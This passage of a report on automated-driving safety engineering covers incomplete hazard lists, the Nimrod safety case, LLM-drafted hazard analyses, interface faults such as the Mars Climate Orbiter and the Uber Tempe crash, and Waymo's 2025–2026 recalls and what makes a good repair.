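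System-wide consistency does not remove this limit. A specification that all teams share covers only what somebody thought to write down, and modules trained together learn from the same incomplete data.

A fleet's own records can show roughly how often something new turns up. Suppose engineers log 1,000 unexpected events and sort them by type, and 60 of the events are of a type that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new type:

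chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all events = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

This works because the next event on the road is about as likely to be of a new type as a logged event is when compared with the other 999. Of the 1,000 logged events, 60 are the only ones of their type, so 6% would have been new to a log of all the others. Chance could move the estimate by a percentage point or so.

The estimate does not show how many types are still to come. The 6% could consist of 60 types that each account for one event in 1,000, or 60,000 types that each account for one in a million. In the first case, engineers who dealt with one new type a day would finish in two months. In the second, ten years of work at that rate would reduce the chance only from 6% to about 5.6%. Whether adding safeguards one at a time can ever be enough depends heavily on the number of remaining types, which engineers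 cannot determine from a log of 1,000 events.

The figure also depends on how engineers define a type. If they count a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van and one stepping out from behind a bus as different types, more types will have only one event, and the estimate will rise. If the fleet moves to another city or gets new software, the old log may no longer represent the events it will meet. Events that the car fails to notice may never enter the log. The 6% is a share of events and doesn't measure harm, since a new type of event might be a plastic bag that makes the car brake gently or a child that the car does not detect.

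### The Nimrod safety case

Finding a hazard does not help if nobody deals with it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design had carried this risk for decades, and aircraft in the fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s.

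The aircraft also had a recent safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Haddon-Cave (2017) described its preparation and approval in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers. The Ministry of Defence gave all the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss were not involved, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

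According to Haddon-Cave, 40% of the risks in the safety case were "not closed off or mitigated properly, including the fatal one". He also says that the safety case missed obvious risks and did not address the lack of fire suppression where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Both can be true if the analysts recorded a fire risk in that area without working out how serious it was. In that case, the method had led them to the right place, and the failure came afterwards.

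The extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* is harsher and calls the production of the safety case a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". It assigns substantial responsibility to the manufacturer BAE Systems, which worked with a Ministry of Defence project team and had the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings, apologised and said it had already applied the lessons.

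Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the argument was right. He said these faults also occurred outside the armed forces. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

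A single disaster cannot show how often this happens, and the Nimrod was unusual because the analysts were examining a design already decades old. But the case does show that the number of hazards or pages in a list is a poor measure of how much safer the list has made anyone.

### Drafts by language models

Language models greatly reduce the work of producing those pages. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a doctoral thesis supported by Volvo Cars, describes a prototype in which several language-model agents carry out HARA, the car industry's method of rating hazards. A manufacturer often has to repeat much of the safety work each time it updates its driving software, and the thesis presents the prototype as a way to shorten the design phase. It also examines how such models could support safety concepts, code generation and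 monitoring with less involvement from engineers, and what safeguards this would require.

Speed and completeness need separate tests. Suppose a vehicle has 100 hazards, and a model drafts a list of 50, of which experts accept 45. The acceptance rate is 90%, but the list contains fewer than half of the vehicle's hazards. Experts can easily delete wrong entries they can see, but to notice missing ones they have to repeat the original search, and a fluent, well-formatted draft may make them less inclined to do that.

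A better test would use a system with faults that the organisers know about but that neither the model nor the experts have seen. It would compare experts working alone with experts working from the model's draft, and count the faults each group missed. Running the same model twice and comparing the lists would be a poor substitute, because its training is the same in both runs and it is likely to miss the same things.

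A model could still be useful if it and the engineers miss different hazards. A team that already has its own list risks little by asking the model for a second one and checking any new entries. Starting from the model's draft is riskier, because the draft may determine where the engineers look.

### What an incomplete list is worth

Defenders of hazard analysis can accept nearly all of this and reply that an incomplete list still lets engineers remove the hazards on it. In the collision avoidance study, a team with both lists could deal with 30 hazards even if another 8 remained. In the Good-Turing example, 94% of the next events would be of types the engineers had already seen and could have prepared for. A safeguard can also work against causes that nobody listed. If the robotaxi slows beside parked vans, it has more time to stop whether the person who steps out is a child, a cyclist or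 someone in a costume the detector has never seen.

The reply is sound as long as engineers deal with the listed hazards and their safeguards do not create worse ones. It is weaker if a few unlisted hazards account for most of the harm. It also depends on how people behave once they have the list. Haddon-Cave says that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If a company puts more cars on the road because its list looks complete, the extra exposure to unlisted hazards could outweigh the benefit of dealing with the listed ones.

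Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. The government later set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the defence procurement organisation, counts this among the review's most significant outcomes.

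He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should identify where work remains. The robotaxi's engineers might record that a speed cap controls the risk beside parked vans, but that the car still sometimes loses track of people behind mirrors. The operator could then keep its cars off streets near schools at the start and end of the school day until the engineers fix the tracking.

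## Why do systems fail when each module does what it was built to do?

A module can meet its specification and still help cause an accident, because the specification left something out or because two teams interpreted the data passed between their modules differently. Spacecraft engineers kept some of the earliest detailed records of such faults. For road vehicles, one of the fullest records covers a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

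### Counting the faults

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of two NASA space probes, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. From each fault she worked back to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the project's methods that made the mistake likely. The faults fell into four kinds:

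- Behavioural faults, where the software has the right function but performs it wrongly, made up 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors.
- Operating faults are missing operations, often a missing check that the data entering a module are reasonable.
- Conditional faults are nearly always wrong values in a condition or a limit.
- Interface faults are incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

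Interface faults therefore shared the remaining 48% and 53% with operating and conditional faults, and were probably well under half of either total. But their share depends on how faults are classified. In this scheme, a module that accepts absurd data because nobody wrote a check has an operating fault, even though the problem arises at the interface between two modules.

Lutz traced interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between a development team and other groups, often the systems engineers, and seldom to poor communication within a team. The other three kinds of fault came mainly from misunderstood requirements. In nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing altogether, so testing the module against its written requirements couldn't have revealed the omission.

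Her sample contains only errors that survived until late testing and were caught there, so we can learn little from it about errors that reviewers removed earlier or that surfaced in flight. Some requirements may also be impossible to know in advance. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that engineers of complicated, highly interactive systems keep discovering requirements after deployment.

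*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) sorts 499 bugs from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of affected component. Sorting by component works well for a bug that belongs to one module, but less well for one that involves two. For example, if perception drops an object's track and prediction restarts it at zero speed, programmers could repair either module, and the bug may be listed under whichever one they changed.

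*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) gives a qualitative account of the communication problem in a German research project with four prototype automated vehicles. Modules were meant to report how well they were performing so that a vehicle could adapt when something degraded, but it was often unclear which information each group needed from the modules' interfaces.

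In one example, the safety engineers want to know the probability that perception will miss a pedestrian at a crosswalk. No module can measure that while driving. The perception experts can offer substitutes, such as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, the time of day or the weather. If the planning team then treats the uncertainty estimate as the probability of a missed pedestrian, both modules will run correctly and the planner may still drive too fast.

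### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because of a mismatch in units. During its nine-month flight, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to slow the spinning wheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Software at Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, calculated the size of each push in pound-force seconds, but navigation software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the numbers as newton-seconds.

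One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so a push of 10 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 2.25, and the navigators counted less than a quarter of its effect. These small errors added up over months. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to pass about 226 km above Mars, but it came in at about 57 km, too low to survive the atmosphere.

Both programs ran and did their arithmetic correctly. The Lockheed Martin program violated the interface specification, which called for metric units, but it would have passed a test that compared its output with a hand calculation in pounds. A simple range check in the navigation software would probably have missed the error too, because firings vary in size and a small one looks normal. Engineers could have exposed the mismatch by running data from one firing of known size through both programs. They could also have specified the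 unit in a contract that states what each module assumes and guarantees, in a form that software can check.

Agreement between documents would not have been enough. In about 1968, the Apollo lunar module's interface document and simulator models were both wrong, in a way that drove the descent engine's mounts in the wrong direction. Engineers corrected this before flight.

### Six seconds in Tempe

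On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

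The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the system predicted where an object would go. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined a goal typical of that label with the object's tracking history, its earlier positions. For example, it normally expected a vehicle to continue along its lane. Two rules turned out to matter:

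- When an object's label changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | The car |
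|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Travels at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
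| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continues |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

The car did slow slightly over the last few seconds, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

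The perception module never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, but it detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision and kept detecting her until impact. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 1.4 metres sideways every second, so one second of uninterrupted positions would have shown that she was neither stationary nor travelling along a lane. The system repeatedly discarded those positions because its classification of her kept changing.

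The decision 1.5 seconds before impact shows the effect most clearly. The pedestrian's label had changed back to "other", so the system treated her as a fixed obstacle and planned to pass on her right. But she was walking from the car's left to its right, into the planned path, and the plan was useless within 0.3 seconds.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) call an output unstable if a small change in the input can change it greatly. They advise engineers to trace whether later stages dampen or amplify the instability. Their example is an air traffic controller receiving advice from an AI system, but the idea applies equally well between two pieces of software. In Uber's system, the changes in the pedestrian's label would have done little harm if the prediction stage had kept her earlier positions,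 but each change also removed the evidence of her motion.

### One second without braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

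In this report's terms, the one-second delay was an interface patch between detection and braking. It dealt with a weakness in perception, but it depended on the operator to respond to hazards during that second. The system did not alert her until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Under another rule, the car would then brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alert and slow down gradually. The car would therefore brake more gently when it could no longer prevent a collision, even though braking hard at that point can still make an otherwise fatal impact survivable.

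Even without the delay, the car would have reached the point of impact at somewhat over 30 mph, by a rough calculation. From the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from that point when the emergency began. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum allowed. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and no delay, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

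The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. The companies had recognised a possible feature interaction, in which two features that each work alone cause a failure when they act on the same situation, and had avoided it by switching one off.

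Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have started. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, produced better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

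### What each approach would have caught

A team working for system-wide consistency would have had good reason to object to discarding an object's tracking history when its label changed. If perception and prediction share one record of where an object has been, giving the object a new label doesn't erase that record. Uber made this change after the crash.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough. In the entries at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had just stayed the same and the system used tracking history, yet it predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane. That history covered only a fraction of a second, and a longer one might have outweighed the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow lanes.

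Hazard analysis was better suited to catching the delay. An STPA analyst who asked why the software might not brake for a pedestrian would find the suppression rule and then ask how the operator knows that she has to act. An FMEA limited to broken parts would have missed both.

The analysis would have given engineers reason to question the delay, but it would not have settled what to do about it. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there is also dangerous, particularly with another car close behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the fleet's 37 recorded crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not say whether false braking caused any of them. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen at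 45 mph.

Neither approach does much about a situation that nobody expects, but people at Uber did expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The software still could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between junctions.

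This resembles what Lutz found on the spacecraft projects, where the problem was communication between teams. One team was training drivers for an event that another had left out of the software. Someone who compared the training exercises with the list of goals in the prediction software could have found the gap in an afternoon. A hazard analysis that included the operators would probably have found it too, as would a serious effort to get the two teams to share their assumptions.

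Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests the crash was avoidable with the sensors already on the car. The simulation does not show which change mattered most, because the new version retained tracking history, allowed for jaywalking, removed the braking delay and included other changes. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers already knew in detail.

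### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency also contributed to the crash, and the NTSB attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture.

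The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. So it had evidence that some operators were not watching the road, even though its software depended on them to do so. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager.

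Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two operators to one. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave that task to the driver, who used a simpler tablet. This change allowed Uber to run more test cars, but it removed a person who had also watched the road and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

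Uber made three decisions that were each easier to defend if the other safeguards were in place. It suppressed false braking, which is less risky with two alert people in the car. It used one operator, which is less of a worry if Volvo's emergency braking is on. It also switched off Volvo's braking, which matters less if the replacement brakes at least as well. The NTSB found that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the Volvo system it had switched off.

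When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two operators again, a camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. It had also set up a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars.

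## What happens when faults are repaired where they appear?

After the Tempe crash, Uber and Volvo worked out a rule for deciding which system's braking command takes priority. This rule is an interface patch, a local fix that leaves the parts on either side unchanged. The one-second braking delay that Uber removed was also an interface patch.

Engineers have good reasons to like patches. A patch may be only a few lines long, so a colleague can read all of it, and the team can replay the event that exposed the fault to see whether the patch works. Retraining a large neural network might remove the same fault, but it can also change how the car behaves in unrelated situations, so the team has to recheck its behavior there too.

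Small repairs can also reach the road quickly. In autumn 2025, Waymo found that its robotaxis were driving past stopped school buses. It approved a repair on 30 October, began installing it on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form Waymo used to report the recall to the regulator. A company must describe on the form how the repaired product differs from the recalled one, which can take a single sentence if only one rule has changed.

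### Conflicts between features

Many patches resolve feature interactions, which are conflicts like the one Uber and Volvo foresaw between their braking systems. A feature is a function that engineers can describe on its own, such as keeping a set distance from the car ahead or making way for an ambulance. Two features conflict when, for example, one commands the car to stay where it is and the other commands it to move out of the way.

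The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of features. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three. Twenty features give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and adding a twenty-first creates another 20 pairs and 190 triples. A patch has its own conditions and effect on the car, so it can conflict with other rules just as a feature can.

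Most combinations of features are harmless. Engineers can set aside many pairs that never command the same part of the car, but features can also affect each other through the car's motion. One feature might slow the car, and the lower speed might then activate another.

A fixed ranking of all 20 features would settle every direct conflict, but sometimes wrongly, because the right order depends on the situation. Making way for a fire engine should usually outrank staying in lane, but not if the only free space is a pavement with people on it. Engineers therefore write rules for choosing between features in different situations, and these rules can be wrong too.

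Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues searched for such failures in driving features and repaired the rules that choose between those features. In this kind of search, a program generates simulated traffic scenes and scores each one by how close the car came to breaking a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. It keeps the scenes with the narrowest margins, changes them slightly and runs them again, which usually exposes failures in fewer runs than trying scenes at random.

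A repair program can work in a similar way, but it changes the rules and keeps the scenes the same. It might alter a threshold or swap the order of two rules, rerun all the scenes, and keep the change if it removes failures without adding new ones. But if no scene contains a school bus with a city bus waiting behind it, the repaired rules may still handle that case badly. The program will also not count driving past a school bus as a failure if none of the requirements mentions school buses.

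### The school bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

In its filing, Waymo traced this to features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the path.

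Waymo's cars had these features before the fault appeared. It arose only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed the method for predicting other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes led the software to classify the car as blocking a priority vehicle when the car should have stayed where it was. The failure therefore involved the rule for stopping, the rule for making way and the prediction method. Engineers who had tested only the two rules together before August might well have found nothing wrong.

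The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, the last for an event on 14 November, and there were no collisions. After the repair, making way for other vehicles no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The same release included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses.

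An engineer who favours system-wide consistency could fairly object that a school bus with its arm out is stopped on purpose, so a car cannot be holding it up. If every part of the software had described the bus as "stopped for children", nothing would have triggered the feature for making way. That repair would be more thorough than a new priority rule, but it would cover only part of the fault, because Waymo's filing also mentions *other* priority vehicles. If a city bus is waiting behind the robotaxi, the robotaxi is in its way even when every module uses the same description, so somebody still has to decide that the children come first.

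### Violations after the update

Waymo announced the recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. It declined a request from the Austin school district to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo was installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it.

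Later incidents are harder to explain that way. In an email to Waymo on 24 November, an NHTSA official mentioned 19 documented incidents in Austin (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January, and a district spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall. That is 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year and four in the next two months, which included the winter holidays. The rate probably fell, but with numbers this small it is hard to say by how much.

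NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January incidents in detail. On the morning of 12 January, an unoccupied Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

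These preliminary findings do not mention the feature for making way. The car apparently broke the same traffic law for a different reason: a person gave it a wrong answer, which the November change to the software's priorities would not have prevented.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

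The update could still have greatly reduced the rate of violations per car, even if a majority of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year later. If violations had continued at the same rate on every school day, roughly four-fifths of them would have come after the update. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) estimates that the fleet also grew by nearly 90% in the roughly eight months to May 2026.

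Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate that rate, because NHTSA's public document hides the total number of incidents, as the blog Bot Mutiny (2026) points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*. Waymo's figure also has a weakness, since a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. Still, the cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, and NHTSA is now investigating why.

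### Detecting water and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

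The perception system worked at least partly on 20 April, and the failure was in the response, which the filing does not explain. The software may have applied a compromise suited to shallow water. Slowing down without stopping makes sense for a puddle, and stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision, but slowing down alone does not keep a car out of deep water.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. Its first remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) but left their response to water unchanged. From the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This was quick and probably prevented some incidents, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. A car that meets an unexpected flood may react as the San Antonio car did.

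NHTSA treated the remedy as incomplete. In a letter dated 11 May 2026 (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*), it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which the company was still developing.

### Repeated entries into closed lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. The events up to June in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended by Waymo on 2 July. The later events come from two accounts of a second recall, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

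| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software between 16 and 29 June |
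| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more incidents, in construction zones marked with cones | Added restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

Waymo said that each car's software in the May events had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second problem resembles the school bus fault. Avoiding hazards and staying out of coned-off lanes are normally right, but the software chose wrongly when it could not do both. Always staying out of the closed lane would also be a mistake, because an empty closed lane may be the safest place to go if a lorry is about to hit the car.

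The June update dealt with both reasons. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more appropriate priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures, added more help from remote assistants, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

Slowing down inside the zone is a useful addition because it reduces the danger whatever led the car there. But it works only if the car detects the zone, and detection was one of the things that failed in May. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo's November filing still describes cars that may continue at high speed after entering a closed lane.

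The restrictions of 6 November also failed to prevent the three incidents on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department then barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways, calling their use there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States and recalled 4,488 cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy.

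### Reading the recall record

Waymo builds its driving software around a shared model, yet it has needed specific repairs for school buses, floods and construction zones. So even a highly integrated system can need repairs for particular situations. This is evidence against the strongest claims for system-wide consistency, but it isn't evidence that consistency is useless, since nobody knows how many repairs a less integrated Waymo system would have needed.

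The recalls do not show that patching is worse than redesigning or retraining the whole system, either. There is no comparison fleet whose engineers responded to the same faults that way, and such a fleet might have had just as many repeat incidents. Successful repairs are also less visible, because a fault that never comes back produces no second recall and little news.

Some of these repairs may not have been interface patches. Waymo's filings describe what the new software does but seldom how it works. For example, Waymo could have added a rule or retrained part of the software so that a car no longer prioritizes making way over staying stopped. In all three filings, for school buses, floods and the first construction zone recall, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, though it gave some causes elsewhere in them.

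The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars met each situation. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November occurred over a period with about three million trips. Most of those trips probably never came near a closed freeway lane, so the rate per trip would understate how often cars entered a closed lane when they met one. Eleven entries would be a low rate if the cars met 100,000 closures in that time, but an alarming one if they met 200.

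The closed-lane record does support the narrower criticism that Waymo returned its cars to freeways with too little evidence that they would stay out of closed lanes in general. It did so after the April events and again after the June update, and each time more cars entered closed lanes. The criticism holds whether the later incidents had new causes or the earlier repairs had not worked.

### What a good repair includes

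A collision in May 2026 shows how a team can look beyond the immediate fault. Tiền Phong reports that a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the junction ahead was clear, the car moved off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was temporarily hidden. It completed an update on 6 November and filed a recall on the same day as the second closed-lane recall.

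The narrow repair is to make the software remember an officer's stop signal. Engineers looking for the wider class of fault would start by asking what else the car must keep obeying after losing sight of it. For example, a passing lorry can hide a school bus's stop arm, and a van can hide the cones at the start of a closed lane. The pedestrian behind a van's mirror in the earlier half-second filter example belongs to the same class. The engineers might find that one change to how the software stores hidden objects and commands would cover all these cases, or that each needs its own rule. Either way, they would not have to wait for a separate accident to find each one.

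The team also needs to look for other causes of the same outcome. For the school bus, it would start from the requirement that the car stay stopped while the bus's signals are active, then list the ways the car might fail to do so. The software might determine that the car is blocking someone, fail to detect the lights, lose track of the stop arm or receive bad advice from a remote assistant. This is much like the last step of STPA. A team that had done it in October 2025 could have asked whether one mistaken "No" should be enough to send a car past a bus.

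After changing the software, the engineers run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles cases that earlier versions handled correctly. For the school bus repair, they would replay the original incidents with different speeds, distances and lighting. They would also test situations in which the car should move, such as when the bus has switched off its lights or an ambulance is waiting behind a parked bus that has no signals on. Otherwise, a repair that made the car freeze near every bus would pass.

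These tests have to run before every release, even when nobody has changed the repaired feature. The August 2025 software release made an old feature dangerous by changing the predictions it used. If Waymo's tests had included enough encounters with school buses and other priority vehicles, they could have caught the fault before September.

A modest number of successful tests provides little evidence about a rare failure. Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence. So 300 encounters without a violation rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100, but it takes about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

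Replaying only the 12 incidents that led to citations would be far too small a test, and the engineers already knew those cases when they wrote the repair. Simulation can supply thousands more, but real streets will include cases that nobody simulated, so the company has to keep counting encounters and violations on those streets after the update. It could decide before the next incident how many violations would make it withdraw the cars from streets near schools.

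## Can shared assumptions in development prevent interface faults?

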